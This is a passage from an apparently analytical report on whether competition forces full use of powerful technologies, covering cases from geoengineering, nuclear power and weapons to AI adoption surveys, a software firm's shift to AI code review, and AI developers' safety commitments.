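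The largest sums are at stake in geoengineering, here meaning spraying fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight, as large volcanic eruptions do. In AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Geoengineering* (2023), Heninger estimates that this would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and save the world $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. No government has tried it. Before 2006, a taboo limited scientific journals to one or two papers a year on the subject. Then Paul Crutzen, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, broke the taboo, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than 50 a year.

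Outdoor geoengineering experiments were easier to stop. Scientists tried to run two between 2010 and 2023, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed geoengineering, public funders followed their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against each proposed test. Governments would not use a method without field tests of its safety, yet opponents rejected the tests partly because nobody had shown that the method was safe.

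Heninger considers the risks of reflecting sunlight much smaller than those of unchecked warming, but this is disputed. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports fears that the particles would shift regional weather and ruin harvests, and that if people stopped spraying after some decades, the suppressed warming would arrive all at once. Gruener, who wants more research, writes in *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question* (2026) that nobody can yet say whether the world could ever use the method responsibly.

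The restraint on solar geoengineering now seems to be weakening. Make Sunsets, a small American company, releases sulphur dioxide from balloons and sells "cooling credits", according to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026). Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that Stardust, a better-funded company, had raised 75 million dollars by September 2026. IO+ reported that Stardust planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April 2026. The UN biodiversity convention imposes a de facto moratorium on large-scale use but does not explicitly forbid small commercial research. Researchers, advocates and funders have held a closed-door meeting on the subject in Iceland, according to Heatmap's *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026).

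Stardust hopes to sell to governments. It has few other possible customers because everyone gets the cooler climate whether they pay or not. Heninger's figures for single actors are therefore much smaller than his figure for the world. A large country might gain around 10 billion dollars a year. A coastal city could protect itself with dikes for the same money or less. An oil company would have to spend a large part of its profits and might lose customers in the scandal.

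France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from nuclear power, but other rich countries have rejected or restricted it. Italy closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and 94 per cent of voters rejected a return in 2011. Germany decided on its final phase-out after the Fukushima accident that year and shut its last reactors in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulator kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while plants were under construction. American reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation: Nuclear Power* (2023), and construction almost stopped.

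The same study estimates what Americans gave up. A fifth of their electricity is about 800 million megawatt-hours a year. If nuclear plants could supply it for 20 dollars per megawatt-hour less than coal, the country would save 16 billion dollars a year, and cleaner air would prevent about 20,000 deaths. But the 20-dollar saving is optimistic, because one of the calculations behind it assumes that American builders could match South Korean construction costs, which are about a quarter as high. Compared with natural gas, the direct saving would be close to zero.

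The figures for Germany are firmer. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, economists cited by AI Impacts, estimate that closing half of the country's reactors added 1.6 billion dollars in operating costs, 1.8 billion in climate damage and about 1,100 deaths from air pollution each year. The closures avoided about 0.2 billion in costs from accident risk and waste.

Germany and Italy could bear these losses because they could burn coal and gas or buy electricity from their neighbours, and lacking reactors did not put them at risk of conquest by a rival. Governments that feel more pressure may be less willing to accept such losses. In May 2025, the American president ordered a reform of the country's nuclear regulator. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, say the government justified this partly by citing an alleged AI arms race.

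The third case is challenge trials for vaccines. In an ordinary late-stage trial, researchers give thousands of volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose a much smaller group to the disease, which can give an answer in about two months. During the COVID-19 pandemic, 38,000 people in 166 countries offered to take part in such trials, but the first one began only after regulators had approved several vaccines. AI Impacts (2023) estimates that challenge trials could have brought vaccines two months sooner, and that shortening the pandemic by two months would have saved the United States 0.8 to 1.8 trillion dollars and about 100,000 lives. A second method, which compares monthly deaths before and after vaccination began, gives an estimate of only 20,000 lives saved.

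A challenge trial might not have saved those two months. AI Impacts assumes that researchers could have finished their preparations by July 2020, but also says that preparing a challenge trial takes at least eight months. Scientists identified the virus in January 2020, so a trial prepared at that speed would have started in September and ended in November, when the first results of the ordinary trials came out. Researchers could have gone faster by skipping the preparations and exposing volunteers directly to sick people, an idea that AI Impacts itself calls very speculative. Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19* quotes Kirsten Lyke, a vaccine researcher, who pointed out that the disease was common enough in the United States for very large ordinary trials.

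In all three cases, the people who said no would not have shared in the gains. The clearest example is the ethics boards that review medical research. A board may become notorious if a volunteer dies, but it gets little credit if a vaccine arrives early. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), Rick Korzekwa draws lessons from Heninger's studies. He thinks regulators can hold out against gains of many billions of dollars partly because they don't share in them.

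Korzekwa mainly questions whether the temptation was as large as the totals suggest. For example, the benefits of nuclear power include cleaner air, which a power company cannot sell. Heninger thinks that Pfizer or Moderna could have earned billions more by releasing a vaccine two months earlier, but Korzekwa is unsure, because demand was not changing that quickly. He can't tell whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. Even $10 billion is a lot of money to give up, but none of these actors gave up something it needed to survive.

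### Nuclear weapons

States have had better reasons to want nuclear weapons. A state that builds them keeps the advantage for itself, may owe its survival to them, and can be confident that they work. Nuclear weapons are the closest precedent for limiting the spread of a decisive technology.

Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, traced the decisions of every country known to have considered nuclear weapons since the late 1930s. Thirty-one countries at least explored a weapons programme, 17 launched one (another summary of Bleek's paper says 16), and 10 acquired weapons they could deliver. About a third of the countries that explored the idea acquired a bomb, compared with more than half of those that launched a programme. Of the 21 that never acquired one, 14 had not launched a programme. Giving up was probably easier before there were laboratories and careers to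 defend.

Eight countries have tested nuclear weapons, according to Wellerstein's *Proliferation, Nuclear*. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China did so between 1945 and 1964, and only India, Pakistan and North Korea have followed. Israel has never said that it has nuclear weapons but has probably had them since the 1960s, which brings the number of nuclear states to nine. South Africa built six weapons and destroyed them before its first free elections in 1994, according to Barksdale's history of the bomb for the History Channel's website.

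People in the early 1960s expected many more countries to get nuclear weapons than did. In March 1963, President John F. Kennedy warned that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. He was describing what might happen if efforts at control failed, so the smaller number doesn't prove that he misjudged the pressure to build them. About thirty countries have at some time had the technical capacity to build a bomb, so lack of skill doesn't explain why so few have done so.

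Secrecy contributed little to this result. Soviet spies obtained the main American designs during the Second World War. In the 1960s, an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and within about three years they had a design that experts considered workable.

The material remained scarce. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and a uranium weapon usually needs about 90 per cent. Raising the share takes a large plant, typically with thousands of centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which forms in reactor fuel. Workers must then separate it chemically from intensely radioactive waste. Both routes require buildings, specialised equipment and years of work, so other governments have time to notice and object.

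Governments took more than twenty years to build a system of control on this basis. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of the raw materials and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation* records that the plan had wide support but failed because the Soviet Union intended to veto it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites one explanation from Boudreaux and colleagues, that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

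Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, the five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons and promised to negotiate about disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build any in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and accepted inspections. According to Boudreaux and colleagues, the superpowers could agree on this because by then each was vulnerable to the other, and both gained if no more states got nuclear weapons. The treaty was unequal, like the Baruch Plan, but this time the Soviet Union was among the states it favoured.

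*Nuclear Weapons Programs Worldwide*, an online historical overview, notes that very few new programmes began after 1970. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason, since the countries that signed most readily often had little interest in a bomb, and India, Pakistan and Israel never signed. The treaty's inspectors, from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), measure and seal nuclear material and check that none has gone missing, but they can easily miss undeclared sites. Iraq ran a secret programme in the 1980s while it was a member of the treaty, and inspectors learned its full extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. North Korea joined the treaty, left, and tested a bomb in 2006.

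Help with civilian technology, the other half of the bargain, also had a drawback. Thousands of foreign scientists studied nuclear science under the American Atoms for Peace programme, which began in the 1950s, and Lumen Learning notes that many of them later worked on secret weapons programmes at home.

Alliances and threats also did much to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. West Germany and Japan had the industry to build a bomb but could rely on American protection. When South Korea and Taiwan began secret work on a bomb, the United States pressed them to stop, and both depended on it too heavily to refuse. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in Iran. This kind of pressure works on states weaker than those applying it, and it would not have stopped the Soviet Union or China.

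A promise of security also has to be credible. Ukraine inherited thousands of Soviet warheads in 1991 and sent them to Russia in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. It never had full control of those weapons, so it is unclear how much protection it gave up. But Russia has since invaded Ukraine twice, and any state considering disarmament will remember that.

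Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons depended on scarce material, inspection, protection and force, and it still failed in several cases. A poor but determined country such as North Korea could get them by making heavy sacrifices. Yet most countries that considered nuclear weapons went without them, even though some of their rivals had them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that every decisive tool must spread to all who can build it.

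States that built nuclear weapons have not used one in war since August 1945. This restraint in use is separate from the restraint that limited their spread. Fear of retaliation explains why the United States and the Soviet Union did not attack each other. It explains less well why the United States lost in Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, without using nuclear weapons on opponents who had none. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald attributes much of this restraint to a taboo that developed after Hiroshima. Sceptics answer that nuclear weapons would have been little use against guerrillas and would have driven away the user's allies.

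A defender of the maximal-use claim can also reply that states use nuclear weapons every day, as threats. Competition did push the superpowers to accumulate them, and the world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s before falling to around 12,000. But if a threat counts as full use, the term just means whatever use seems worthwhile, and the claim no longer predicts that anyone will fire the weapons.

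### Bans without inspectors or rivals

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but set up no inspections. The United States had already renounced them in 1969, partly because its military saw little use for them. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, much of it under Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked there and in related military laboratories.

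In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its leading scientists, defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, admitted that it existed in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

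The race models would predict this outcome. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can survive only if each side soon notices when the other speeds up, and here that took more than fifteen years. A biological weapons laboratory looks much like a vaccine laboratory, so satellite photographs could not show which one a site was. A rule that nobody can check mainly restrains countries that already want to obey it. The convention still had some value, since the United States kept to it and most other countries never built a comparable programme.

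Japan's limits on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603 to 1868, seem to show that a country can give up a proven weapon for centuries. Portuguese traders had brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese armies were using them by the thousand. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), the American writer Noel Perrin described how the country then went back to the sword, and he took this as proof that people can reverse a military technology.

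Later historians have disputed much of this. The shoguns licensed gunmakers and restricted ownership, but they did not abolish guns. David Howell showed in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009) that villagers kept large numbers of them, mostly to protect crops from wild animals. Armies stopped improving their guns chiefly because the shoguns had ended the civil wars and Japan faced no immediate foreign threat. After American warships arrived in 1853, the Japanese quickly rearmed with modern weapons. Japan had gone two and a half centuries without serious military competition, so its armies' failure to improve their guns is what Dafoe's theory would lead one to expect, and does not show that a ban can survive such competition.

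### Unbuilt technologies and faulty memories

Matthijs Maas has compiled a much longer list. In a forum comment, Maas put it at about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, and said many needed much more investigation. *Paths Untaken* (Maas, 2022) gives a selection. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped work on "death dust", a weapon that would have spread radioactive material. A Soviet committee cancelled an early computer network. In England, inventors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them.

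Maas argues that forgetting such cases distorts our judgement. People remember the weapons that states built and the treaties that failed, but rarely the weapons that stayed on paper. If they do come across one, they tend to assume that it would never have worked, because otherwise states would have raced to build it. In *No True Scotland*, Maas adds the example of wooden towers, 400 to 700 feet tall, that the Kushan people built near modern Peshawar in the second century. Lightning eventually burned them down, so they left far less trace than smaller stone buildings.

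One objection is that many of these technologies really were useless or too expensive. Maas wrote that electric cars lost to petrol cars in America partly because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on the essay, found this very hard to believe. He pointed to batteries, whose energy density rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. A battery car of 1910 could not go far. More buyers might have attracted more investment and produced better batteries sooner, but taste is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

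Teller's bomb is weak evidence for a similar reason. A general gains little from a bomb that destroys a continent if smaller ones can already destroy every city he might target. Maas accepts that some states gave up a technology because they thought it unworkable, too costly or redundant, and that infighting and haggling ended other projects. But he maintains that treaties, public opinion or concern about risks were decisive in a few cases. That modest claim seems right, but it covers far fewer than 160 cases.

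A better test is whether the same technology succeeded where people allowed it. Nuclear weapons pass, and so does nuclear power, since France gets most of its electricity from it. The test can't be applied to geoengineering, death dust or the giant bomb, because nobody has gone ahead with them. Lists of restraint also include only technologies that somebody held back, which is the opposite fault to that of the datasets on diffusion. Neither can be used to work out how often restraint succeeds. Bleek's count comes closer because it includes both the countries that went ahead and those that stopped, but it covers only one technology.

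### What favoured restraint, and whether AI has it

The cases suggest several conditions that make restraint easier. The table compares AI against each one, drawing mainly on Maas, Korzekwa and the literature that Hatz reviewed.

| Condition | Where it mattered | Does AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Builders need a scarce material that inspectors can track | Nuclear weapons | Partly: few firms make the best chips, but anyone can copy a finished model |
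| Outsiders can recognise a violation | Nuclear power; missing for biological weapons | Mostly no |
| No single actor can keep most of the gain | Geoengineering, vaccine trials | No |
| Development is long and brings no profit on the way | Some of the weapons on Maas's list | No |
| The research field is small and young | Geoengineering before 2006 | No longer |
| Those who judge safety do not share the profits | Vaccine trials, nuclear power | Seldom |
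| A frightening event has turned the public against it | Nuclear power after Chernobyl and Fukushima | Less so than for nuclear technology |
| The leading powers all gain from limiting it | Non-Proliferation Treaty | Not clearly |
| Those who abstain get a substitute or protection | CFCs, American allies without the bomb | Unclear |
| A few violations do limited harm | Nuclear power | Perhaps not |

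AI falls furthest short on the financial conditions that helped people hold back other technologies. Korzekwa expects companies to capture the gains from AI more easily than those from nuclear power or geoengineering. A commenter on *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia*, a LessWrong post, notes that a developer can train and sell an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, and that this speed makes it harder to win political support for strict rules. Maas likewise finds that the features that helped single actors hold back, such as public aversion or a long period without profits, are absent or weaker in AI.

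A taboo like the one that kept geoengineering out of the journals would come too late for AI, because so many people have already built their careers on AI. Governments could still create independent judges of safety, and Korzekwa suggests studying the ethics boards as a model. AI companies now mostly decide for themselves when to hold back, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they paused some of their work in 2026.

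Korzekwa writes that outsiders can identify a nuclear power plant early in its construction, whereas training a powerful AI in a data centre may look much like updating a search engine. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed raise the same problem and add that governments disagree about the dangers of AI much more than they did about the bomb after Hiroshima. In one of these works, Baker argues more hopefully that inspectors could overcome this problem if they concentrated on the chips and governments developed the necessary methods in advance.

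The outlook for AI is better than a count of the table's rows would suggest, because nuclear weapons also failed several of these conditions. They gave their owners an enormous advantage that nobody had to share, and early attempts at control achieved little. According to Hatz, the physicist Leó Szilárd urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret before a bomb existed, with limited success at best. The United States first put a formal plan for international control to the United Nations in 1946, after it had used the bomb. Scarce material and a common interest among the strongest states made up for much of this. The outlook for AI therefore depends a great deal on whether advanced chips can play the role that enriched uranium played. Korzekwa expects the lessons of nuclear technology to apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and equipment that is easy to track.

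The last condition in the table could matter even if all the others were favourable. Two nuclear power plants are about twice as dangerous as one, so a country that prevents most of them has prevented most of the danger. But Korzekwa points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. In that case, limiting such systems to nine states, as non-proliferation has done with the bomb, would not be enough unless each of the nine also kept its own system under control.

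## How fully AI is being used at work

Few laws stop an ordinary firm from using AI, and anyone with an internet connection can buy it. If competition makes people use a tool to the full, there should by now be signs of it in how many firms have adopted AI and how intensively they use it.

### What the surveys count

Every two weeks, the US government asks a sample of businesses with employees whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes two changes to the wording. Until November 2025, the question covered AI used "in producing goods or services", and after that it covered AI used in any business function. Since October 2026, after a presidential order renamed the technology, the question has used the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives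 the figures under the oldest wording, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, lists the later figures.

| What the question covered | Two weeks ending | Firms using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Producing goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| Any business function | 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| | 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| | 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
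| The same, as "Super Intelligence" | 18 October 2026 | 24.2% |
| | 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |

The jump in November 2025 came mostly from the new question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* points out that a software company might not have known whether it produced "goods or services". The old wording also missed AI used in finance, sales and customer service. The small dip in October 2026 may also be due to wording. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent when the new name appeared. Nobody has shown that the name was the cause.

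A "yes" means only that somebody in the business used AI for something within a two-week period. A builder whose bookkeeper drafted one letter with a chatbot counts the same as a bank that screens every payment with AI. Large firms have more people who might use it, and 40.7 per cent of firms with at least 250 employees said yes, compared with 21.1 per cent of those with five to nine. According to National Academies material, only around 10 per cent of businesses responded during a special round of AI questions, so the results could be skewed if firms that use AI are more or less willing to reply than others.

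Surveys of workers give higher figures than surveys of firms. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that the share of American workers using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) for their jobs rose from 33 per cent in August 2024 to 41 per cent in November 2025. Part of the difference is that large firms use AI more and employ more people. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Employees can also use a chatbot without telling their employer.

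People use AI much less intensively than any of these figures suggest. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69 per cent of firms used AI and that more than two thirds of executives used it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. According to *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, a revised version from October 2026 puts the share of firms using AI at 78 per cent and still finds only a slight effect on productivity.

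Small businesses show the same gap. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its training programme for small-business owners in August 2026. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of them used AI, but only 15 per cent had fully integrated it into their core operations. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) reports that 88 per cent of small and mid-sized firms had tried AI and 44 per cent used it often. Neither group represents all firms, and people who answer a survey about AI may be unusually interested in it, so full integration may be even rarer among firms in general.

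The claim that competition forces people to use every tool to the full is therefore wrong about offices in 2026. It could still prove right later, because use of AI is rising and people need time to learn a new tool. A company that removed most of the usual obstacles to using AI is a better test.

### A company that ordered its engineers to double their output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records on 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company paid for commercial AI coding tools and set no limit on their use. It measured success by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for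 review, and merging it adds those changes to the product.

Output by this measure did double, from 21.2 pull requests a month for the average active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. But part of the increase was a general trend that also affected developers whose use of AI had not changed. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

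The order itself had little effect. Output rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI and doubled after about nine months of use. Developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, because the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. But He and colleagues could not measure the value of the extra code to the company or its customers.

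Spending on the main coding tool rose much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, it went from 42 to 856 dollars per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose to about 1.7 times their earlier level, so the tool's cost per pull request increased more than tenfold. Even 856 dollars a month is little compared with an engineer's salary, so the company may have been right to keep spending, but the increase suggests that later uses of the tool added less than the first ones. Starting to use AI raised output by about 44 per cent in repositories (collections of code) created since 2022. In older repositories, the estimate was 12 per cent, too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

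The additional output created more work for the people who check code. Pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. The company handled the difference mainly by using AI to review code.

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

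Code quality did not visibly suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes. He and colleagues caution that these measures would miss slower damage, such as code becoming hard to maintain.

Kulveit and colleagues predict that companies insisting on close human oversight will lose to those that give it up. At this company, the pressure came from a target rather than directly from a rival, but it worked in a similar way. Once AI wrote most of the code, careful reading by people became the slowest step, and the company cut back on reading instead of slowing the writing. Heavy use of a tool for one task can create pressure to use it for the next task too.

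He and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper bound, not an industry average, because the company was enthusiastic about AI, had unlimited tool budgets and owned a lot of new code. Earlier studies they cite found speedups of 21 to 56 per cent on isolated tasks and a 19 per cent slowdown among experienced open-source developers.

### Using AI because others use it

Most surveys don't distinguish firms that adopt AI because it works from firms that adopt it because their rivals have. Shopify made effective AI use "a fundamental expectation" of its employees, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools, according to He and colleagues. These policies show that managers want their staff to use AI, but not that competitors forced the decision. Many managers may be acting on hope. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen almost no effect so far, but expected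 AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4 per cent over the next three years.

Interviews offer only hints about how fully AI is being used at work. For *Making Sense of AI Limitations*, Übellacker (2025) interviewed seven experts who introduce AI into organisations. He found that a workplace becomes ready for AI when people learn its limits through practice, help one another and turn what they learn into rules. His evidence for competitive pressure comes from earlier research, including a study which found that competitive markets drive firms to build AI capabilities aggressively. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) cites interviews at American public agencies, where pressure from outside organisations strongly influenced decisions about AI. Public agencies have no market rivals, so competition cannot be the only reason organisations follow one another.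 In the paper's own survey, one practitioner had warned a client that a system for extracting details from leases might make things up, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

Competition can also reward people for not using AI. In the PYMNTS survey, 23 per cent of small and mid-sized firms said they had gained customers who specifically wanted a person to do the work. But firms with growing revenue were about twice as likely to use AI often as firms with flat revenue. That could mean that AI helps firms grow, or that growing firms have more money to spend on it.

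When people adopt a tool because others have, everyone can end up worse off. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, a preliminary theoretical paper, models workers who are judged against the average. If y is a worker's output and ȳ is average output, the worker receives

y − χ × max(0, ȳ − y)

where χ is the penalty for each unit by which the worker falls short. Using AI in place of one's own thinking raises output now. But people keep their skills by working through problems themselves, so heavy use reduces what they can do later, when the AI fails or the task is beyond it.

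As a simplified example, suppose moderate use of AI produces 100, while heavy use produces 110 but makes the worker lose skill worth 15. Let χ be 1.

| Value to one worker | Others use AI moderately | Others use AI heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate use | 100 | 90 |
| Heavy use | 95 | 95 |

If the others use AI moderately, a worker does best to do the same. If they use it heavily, average output rises to 110, and a moderate user loses 10 for falling behind. She does better by using it heavily too, and everyone ends up with 95 instead of 100. As in the stag hunt, both moderate use by everyone and heavy use by everyone are equilibria. With a penalty below 0.5, heavy use would no longer be an equilibrium, because falling behind would hurt her less than the lost skill.

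Meng gives two more reasons why people would adopt too much AI. Workers who rely on the same AI systems will fail at the same time, and society loses people who can notice when AI is wrong. No individual worker bears all the harm from either. Meng proposes a tax on AI use that rises as unverified work builds up relative to people's skill without AI. The model also predicts that people under pressure to produce will respond to AI failures by adding more AI. The software company's use of AI to review AI-written code looks similar, although it was prompted by the growing volume of code rather than by a failure.

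The conclusion depends on how much skill people lose. If the loss from heavy use were 5 instead of 15 in the example, everyone would be better off using AI heavily (105 against 100), but they would behave the same way in both cases. The number of firms using AI therefore cannot show whether they use it too much. Meng assumes the loss is large and lasting but does not measure it.

### Projects that organisations gave up

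Chappidi and Singh also looked for AI systems that organisations had stopped building or using. They found 91 in a public repository of AI incidents with 2,109 entries, and 85 per cent of these systems had already been in use. Ethical concerns, most often about bias or privacy, contributed to 81 of the decisions to stop. Public or expert criticism contributed to about half, and legal concerns to about two fifths. But the repository collects controversies, so it overstates the effect of public criticism and misses projects that organisations cancelled quietly.

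To find less publicised cases, Chappidi and Singh surveyed 28 people who work on AI systems, who described 12 abandoned projects. Technical difficulties, such as unsuitable data or poor performance, contributed to 11 of them, and ethical concerns to only three. The respondents also described five projects that their organisations had continued although they thought it better to stop. The sample is far too small to show how often either happens, but it does suggest that organisations mostly drop AI because it doesn't work well enough or costs too much, rather than holding back from something that would give them an advantage.

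An organisation that abandons an AI project may still use as much AI as before. In three cases, the organisation found it cheaper or easier to have someone else build the system. One of them had been trying to build its own language model to compete with industry. Other systems continued in a different form or place. Uber suspended its self-driving cars in Tempe, Arizona, and then continued in Pittsburgh. The recruitment company HireVue removed facial analysis from its screening software but kept the software.

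### Is AI spreading like a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected this gap between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Researchers may improve the models quickly, but companies still have to turn them into useful products, and then workers, firms and laws have to adapt, which takes much longer. They note that about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that its use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

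Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes are most harmful. One example is a tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it independently, it missed two thirds of the cases. Hospitals and regulators therefore have good reason to demand evidence from real use, which takes time to collect. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that competition will make companies give up control of their AI systems. They argue that poorly supervised AI makes too many expensive mistakes, and that governments can require supervision where the market does not. They expect more and more human work to consist of supervising AI.

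Those who expect faster change reply that firms already own the computers and networks AI needs. An employee can start using a chatbot in minutes without asking anyone, and a developer can give millions of users a better model overnight. A system that could do a whole job might also require less reorganisation than one that only helps with parts of it.

The adoption figures support this reply. Between mid-November 2025 and early October 2026, the share of American firms using AI rose by 7.3 percentage points. If it kept rising at that rate, half of all firms would use AI by late 2029, or by about the end of 2028 if adoption followed the usual S-shaped curve. That would be six or seven years after the release of ChatGPT, far less time than American industry took to electrify. Even so, firms don't seem to be rushing into AI faster than they planned. In early 2025, about 9 per cent of firms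 planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption matched those plans, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). The following winter, firms' plans implied 22 per cent within six months, and adoption in July was 21.8 per cent. Useful digital tools also don't necessarily reach every firm. In 2025, only 54.6 per cent of firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, used cloud computing, compared with 20.3 per cent for AI, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026).

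Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case so far on how intensively people use AI at work. The executives' 1.5 hours are about 4 per cent of a forty-hour week, just above the range Narayanan and Kapoor gave for the share of working hours in 2024. Employment has also barely changed. Tabarrok notes that in the government survey of American businesses from the winter of 2025–26, businesses reported no effect of AI on their number of employees in 95.7 per cent of their answers.

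The evidence on high-stakes work is less clear. In early October 2026, 27.6 per cent of American health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6 per cent of all firms. This counts against the idea that organisations doing high-stakes work avoid AI altogether. But the survey question also covers billing and letters, so the figure doesn't show that doctors let AI make diagnoses. Kent Applied reports that nursing and residential care facilities used AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

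The software company is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor to explain. The share of its pull requests labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90 per cent in little more than a year, while the share of checking done by people fell. But developers can usually reverse a bad code change within minutes, which a hospital cannot do with a missed case of sepsis. Intensive use may therefore come quickly to work where mistakes are easy to correct, and much more slowly elsewhere.

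## What AI developers did when safety and competition conflicted

Competition should put the most pressure on the companies that build the most advanced AI models. These companies are often only a few months ahead of one another, and some of them also warn that their product could cause a catastrophe. They had to choose between safety and speed several times in 2026. Outsiders know about these choices mostly from the companies themselves, which decide what to disclose and want to impress customers, investors and governments.

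### A promise to pause

Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under a voluntary framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that older versions defined capability levels and the safety and security measures each level required. If the measures were not ready, Anthropic was supposed to wait. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever the company's AI outgrew its safety procedures.

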